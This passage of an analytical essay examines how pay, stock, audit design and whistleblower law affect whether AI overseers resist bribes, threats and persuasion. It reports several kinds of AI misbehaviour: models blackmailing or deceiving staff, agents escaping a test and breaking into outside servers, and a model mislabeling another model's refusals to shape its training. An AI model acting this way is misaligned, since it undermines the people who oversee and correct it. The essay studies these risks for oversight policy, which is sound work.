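| None | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $2.95 million | $250,000 |
| $1 million | $20.95 million | $2.05 million |

If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, each dollar of threatened harm adds $20 to the required pay premium, and each dollar of reward for reporting an offer removes $20.

High pay is even less useful if the threat is to get the evaluator fired. Suppose a model finds out that an engineer once copied files against the rules and threatens to tell the company. Like a labeler on an insecure contract, the engineer may then lose the job even by staying honest. If the chance of this is s, the condition becomes

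w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/(p − s).

With a $50,000 bribe and 50 per cent detection, the required premium rises from $50,000 to $250,000 if s is 40 per cent. If s is 50 per cent or more, no premium is enough. Leniency towards people who confess to small breaches helps because it lowers s.

Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the official believes the threat. An AI system's threat could be credible, since sending an embarrassing email takes it almost no effort. But for the threat to work, the overseer also has to believe that cooperating will keep the secret from getting out. The system could keep a copy of the secret and use it again next month, and by then the overseer would also have to hide having cooperated. An overseer who expects this has less reason to give in and more reason to report the threat at once.

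Pay still helps with recruitment. In the model, threats discourage able people from becoming officials, and higher wages can attract some of them back. Dal Bó and colleagues warn that these wages may have to be very high if the threats are violent, and suggest that limiting the opportunities for influence may be cheaper. When Colombian judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they reportedly asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of better pay. For an AI company, similar protection could include legal help, security for employees' families and a way to report blackmail without revealing the secret to the whole office.

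People could also use AI systems to make their own threats. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. If AI makes it cheaper to find people's secrets, criminals and states will be able to threaten more overseers and pay them less in bribes.

### Persuasion without a bribe

A model may not need to offer or threaten anything if it can convince an overseer that the wrong decision is right. The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive setup shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Models that made more factual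 claims in a conversation were more persuasive, but methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

These participants were members of the public with nothing to lose by changing their minds, whereas an evaluator has technical knowledge, test results and colleagues to consult. But an evaluator may also spend months with the same system, while the conversations in the study were short. And a model would only have to make one alert look like a false alarm, not change a monitor's political views.

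An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, also from 2025, comes closer to that situation. People answered quiz questions for money while either a human or a Claude model tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one. Participants followed the model's advice about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders', even though the humans could earn bonuses for succeeding. When the advice was wrong, participants earned less. So paying people for correct answers did not fully protect them, though the sums were small and the experiment did not test whether larger ones would have made them more careful.

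An older, informal test involved people whose only task was to refuse. In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a game in which he typed messages as a confined AI system and another person decided whether to let it out, losing money if they did. Yudkowsky won the first two games, which had small stakes, and one of three later games with thousands of dollars at stake. This fits the idea that more money helps people resist, but it is very weak evidence because there were only five games, the transcripts are secret, and a human played the AI.

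### Emotional attachment

Attachment to chatbots is common enough to affect companies' decisions. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In a four-week trial with 981 people that year, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps often answered a user's goodbye with guilt or another emotional appeal. In their experiments, such messages increased users' activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

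Most overseers are not looking for companionship, and a monitor who reads logs may never talk to the model. But red-teamers and evaluators hold long conversations with it, and technical knowledge does not make them immune to its influence. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient. He tried to find it a lawyer and gave documents to a US senator's office. After Google suspended him, he wrote that he might soon be fired, then published his conversations with LaMDA anyway. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

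There is no sign that LaMDA was trying to recruit Blake Lemoine, and he also had other disagreements with Google. But knowing that he could lose a well-paid job did not stop him from going public. A wage premium is as weak a deterrent for staff who are attached to a model as it is for ideological leakers. An employer could instead limit how long one person works with the same model and have someone with less contact decide whether to shut it down.

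### An AI system that needs no accomplice

A model with enough access can do harm without corrupting anyone. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat such a model like an employee who could betray them, because it can leak information or sabotage work using access it already has. The paper cautions that models may not behave in real use as they do in tests.

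Claude models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems without bribing anyone. Anthropic investigated four such cases, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

An AI system could deceive staff rather than bribe or threaten them. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents from the two companies took unauthorised actions online in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. These included an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Someone who falls for such a trick has not weighed a reward against a salary, so training and technical safeguards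 would help more than a raise.

AI systems also increasingly do oversight work themselves, including labeling, and they can be unreliable even when no one bribes them. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 per cent of cases when told that a correct label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, and in 17 per cent when a correct label would protect the refusals. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the results are weak evidence about labeling in general. When the researchers defined compliance more strictly, the 86 per cent fell to 7, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. A lab that replaces poorly paid labelers with a model removes the risk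 that someone will bribe them, but it then has to check whether the model's own preferences affect its labels.

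## When the employer is the corrupting influence: salaries, stock and independence

An AI company can gain from a corrupt or timid overseer. An evaluator who finds a serious danger in a new model may delay its release, which could cost the company far more than a criminal would spend on a bribe. The company can influence the evaluator without offering a bribe, because it already pays their salary.

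The Becker and Stigler theory assumes that the employer wants honest work and dismisses people only for dishonesty. If managers also push out people who report bad news, a wage premium gives staff a reason to keep quiet as well as to refuse bribes, and stock strengthens both motives.

### How unvested stock works as a bond

AI companies typically promise a new employee a fixed number of shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in portions over about four years. An employee who leaves or is dismissed forfeits the unvested shares. Often nothing vests for an initial period, which lasts six months at Anthropic, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

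Unvested stock resembles the bond in the economic theory, but as with salary, only the part that a rival would not match deters anyone. Suppose an engineer joins with $1.6 million in shares vesting evenly over four years, and a rival would always offer the same. If the share price stays flat, an engineer dismissed after one year forfeits $1.2 million but can earn that much in stock from the rival over the next three years, so the bond is worth nothing.

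If the share price has quadrupled, the engineer's unvested shares are worth $4.8 million and dismissal would cost the engineer $3.6 million. The table follows this engineer, assuming the price stays at that level, the company makes no new grants, and it recovers the bribe from anyone it catches.

| Time since joining | Unvested stock | Loss if dismissed | Largest bribe deterred at 5% detection | Largest bribe deterred at 50% detection |
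|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4.8 million | $3.6 million | $189,000 | $3.6 million |
| 2 years | $3.2 million | $2.4 million | $126,000 | $2.4 million |
| 3 years | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $63,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4 years | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Companies usually make further grants at the current share price, so these add to the bond only if the price rises again. The bond can also shrink quickly. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). At $1 trillion, unvested stock worth $2 million on the first day would be worth about $1.1 million.

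Vested stock can still tie people to a private company, because they can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI arranged one in October 2025, in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. After a stock-market listing, staff typically have to wait, often about 180 days, before they can sell their vested shares. Selling weakens the deterrent against theft but makes honest criticism easier, since someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign.

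Stock can deter theft in a way that salary cannot, because a thief who holds shares can lose money without being caught. An engineer with $5 million of shares loses $500,000 if a theft of model weights lowers the price by 10 per cent. Colleagues who hold shares lose money too, which gives them a reason to report anything suspicious.

### The cost of speaking up

A thief tries to stay hidden, but a critic who openly warns the public or a regulator reveals their identity. Suppose each has $3.6 million to lose. A thief with a 5 per cent chance of being caught has an expected loss of $180,000. A critic with a 50 per cent chance of being dismissed has an expected loss of $1.8 million, ten times as much, and receives no bribe to offset it.

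Stock also gives evaluators a stake in the results of their own tests. If an evaluator owns $3 million of shares and a failed test would lower the price by 5 per cent, an honest report costs the evaluator $150,000. Passing the model could lead to a disaster that halves the price, but if the evaluator puts the chance of that at 2 per cent, the expected loss is only $30,000, so passing the model still pays better. The share price also reflects harm to shareholders much more than harm to everyone else. Most test results are too minor to move the price, so this conflict would mainly affect the few that decide a major release.

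Research on accounting fraud suggests that stock options can discourage employees from reporting misconduct. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that American companies granted ordinary employees more options while misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The study did not randomly assign options, so the more generous companies may have avoided allegations because their staff were happier for other reasons.

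Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. But money could encourage people to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

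Some AI staff speak up despite the financial cost. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his stock vested, and he told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest through his stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the sacrifice easier. His case shows that unvested stock does not silence everyone, but not how many people with similar worries stayed until their shares vested and said nothing.

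### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose even their vested stock. Willison (2024) quotes her description of the exit agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. They could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. A termination letter, which mhlakhani (2024) quotes from Vox's later reporting, gave leavers 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity.

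OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a statement that appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, apologised for the provision, and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. According to Business Insider, Altman signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity in April 2023, and Vox found the relevant powers in those papers. His signature does not prove that he had read or understood every clause.

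OpenAI withdrew the provision and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Altman said nobody had lost any stock, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His refusal made his case known, and we know less about people who signed and stayed silent because they left no such record. In June 2024, after OpenAI had changed its policy, current and former AI company staff published an open letter asking for the freedom to raise concerns. Every current OpenAI employee who signed it did so anonymously.

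The right to reclaim vested stock can help deter theft, but OpenAI's clause let the company use that right against people who had only criticised it. A safer clause would cover only theft and bribery, and a court or arbitrator would decide whether either had happened.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case is relevant to what employees stand to lose if they are dismissed, rather than to bribery, since nobody has accused the three of taking money. The dismissals became public on 1 October, when OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

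In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

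Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

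OpenAI disputes this version. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it has not published details. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

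Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence who is right. OpenAI had good reason to take leaks seriously, since its staff had found the hidden recorder in the executive conference room at about the same time. But staff may react to what they believe happened, even if they are wrong. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct OpenAI considered normal a month earlier now led to dismissal, everyone there would have to guess what was still allowed.

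Such uncertainty can also make bribery harder to deter because, as with labelers on short contracts, a job is a weaker reason to stay honest if honest people may lose it too. If an employee can keep a $50,000 bribe even when caught, and taking it carries a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, the required premium is $1 million when honest staff are safe. It rises to $2.5 million if honest staff have a 3 per cent chance of being dismissed for doing their work. Clear written rules about contact with outsiders, which the three asked OpenAI to publish, would lower the risk to honest staff and cost almost nothing.

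Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October. According to Constantin, their letter also says that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the company put its schedule ahead of the employees' warning, and paying those employees more would not have changed that.

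### Auditors chosen and paid by polluters

The best evidence on overseers who depend on the organisation they check comes from industrial plants in India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the ordinary rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to someone more lenient.

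Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants between the two systems (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool |
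| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | Fixed, and high enough to cover proper measurements with a modest profit |
| Checks on the auditor | No systematic checks | Independent engineers repeat a random sample of measurements |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

The researchers tested the auditors' honesty by comparing their readings with independent measurements at the same plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true share was 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just below the limit.

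Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. This is a modest fall compared with how much readings normally vary between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think plants cleaned up because the regulator punished extreme violators, and accurate reports made those violators easier to find.

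The experiment cannot separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the checks on their work, because the same plants got all the changes. Random assignment and the common pool removed the reason to please a client. The repeated measurements made lies easier to detect, and the higher fee covered the cost of honest work and made the job more worth keeping. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for it, so there was no separate group without it. Any of these changes might have produced much of the improvement alone, or they might have worked only together.

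The experiment still helps in judging high pay, because under the ordinary system the plant decided whether an auditor kept the work. A larger fee from the plant would have given the auditor more to lose by reporting the truth. The same salary can encourage or discourage honesty, depending on who can take it away and for what reason.

AI tests are harder to check than emissions tests. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test, but there is often no agreed limit and the model may behave differently the next time, so conflicting results prove little.

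### Who will hire and pay AI auditors

Current American plans have AI companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that Gujarat's experiment removed. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. A company that hires its auditor would normally also pay it and decide whether to use it again. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies will probably choose their auditors before they know the standards.

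Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of leading models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty falls on the developer, which suggests it will choose and pay the auditor unless the state arranges otherwise. Even a legally independent auditor may then want the developer to hire it again the next year.

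American rules for financial auditors reduce this conflict without removing it. An audit firm's staff cannot own shares in a company they audit. A committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its managers, hires the firm, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. A senior member of the audit team who wants a top finance job at the client must wait a year. AI auditors could adopt all of these rules. The one-year wait would limit the implicit bribe of a better-paid job that Brezis and Weiss described.

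Copying Gujarat more closely would mean charging each developer a fee, putting the money in a common pool and letting a public body assign auditors at random. The main difficulty is that few organisations can test leading models, so there might be only a handful to draw from. Some of those would have former colleagues at the developer or disagree strongly with its plans. Developers would also have to share secrets with auditors they did not choose.

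An evaluator that refuses a company's money is still not fully independent if the company controls its access. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. A developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify giving METR less access or ending the work. Altman had publicly promised in September that independent evaluators would get continuing access like an employee's, but a company can back out of a promise more easily than a legal duty.

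Company control also affects what outsiders can learn from an audit. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents. Even an honest auditor cannot correct this if they may report only to the client's managers.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of the companies that train the most capable models. These companies may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about the company's violations of SB 53. They also may not use a contract to prevent such reports, so an exit agreement could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to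 the attorney general.

The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This makes speaking up less risky, although a lawsuit can take years and the employee's stock stops vesting in the meantime.

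The protection doesn't cover everyone the company's oversight depends on. It applies to employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator would normally qualify, but an engineer who notices a danger outside their own job might not. Data labelers who work for a contractor and evaluators at an outside firm are not the developer's employees. The danger must also be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone worried about a smaller harm would have to rely on other laws.

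SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, but journalists and outside evaluators are not among them. If the researchers at OpenAI had told METR something without permission, the law might not have protected them, even if METR was well placed to judge the danger. Protecting disclosures to approved evaluators would help, but it would also give dishonest employees another excuse for passing on secrets. Limiting the protection to evaluators who have agreed to keep the material confidential would reduce that risk.

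American securities law also protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the regulator can pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in cases worth more than $1 million. An evaluator could therefore earn money by exposing an employer that lies to investors about a model's safety. But the reward depends on investors having been deceived, and a company that openly takes a dangerous risk may not have deceived anyone.

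### The case for well-paid insiders

Labs can reply that independence is of little use without knowledge, and that only they can pay for enough knowledge. Internal evaluators can study a model while it is still in training, see data that the company would never share outside, and change tests the same afternoon. An outside team may get only a few weeks with a nearly finished product. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitoring system raised an alert more than 30 hours in advance when the company replayed the events before the Hugging Face breach. An outside auditor could hardly have built and tested that system without the company's records, though detecting a known incident in a replay is easier than catching a new one.

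The careers of the dismissed researchers support this reply. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for other organisations, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both then moved to OpenAI. If labs paid their safety staff much less, people with these skills might not return to outside bodies, because many could earn more by making models more capable.

But expertise only helps if the company acts on it, as the reported warnings before the Hugging Face breach illustrate. Inside and outside evaluators also depend on each other. METR needed someone inside OpenAI who understood the systems, and an insider's findings are more credible to the public when an outsider can confirm them.

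A lab can pay its internal experts well without giving them such a large financial stake in a model passing its tests. It could replace stock with cash of similar value and hold back part of that cash for several years, with employees forfeiting it only for theft or bribery. The payment would not depend on the share price, and employees would keep it even if the company dismissed them for disagreeing. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers responsible for a release date, could decide on evaluators' pay and dismissal. Some staff would turn down such a contract while the share price was rising fast, and those who accepted it would have less reason to protect the company's secrets than if they held stock. The lab could pay the people who decide whether a model passes this way and let those who guard the weights keep their stock, since guards have no test results to distort.
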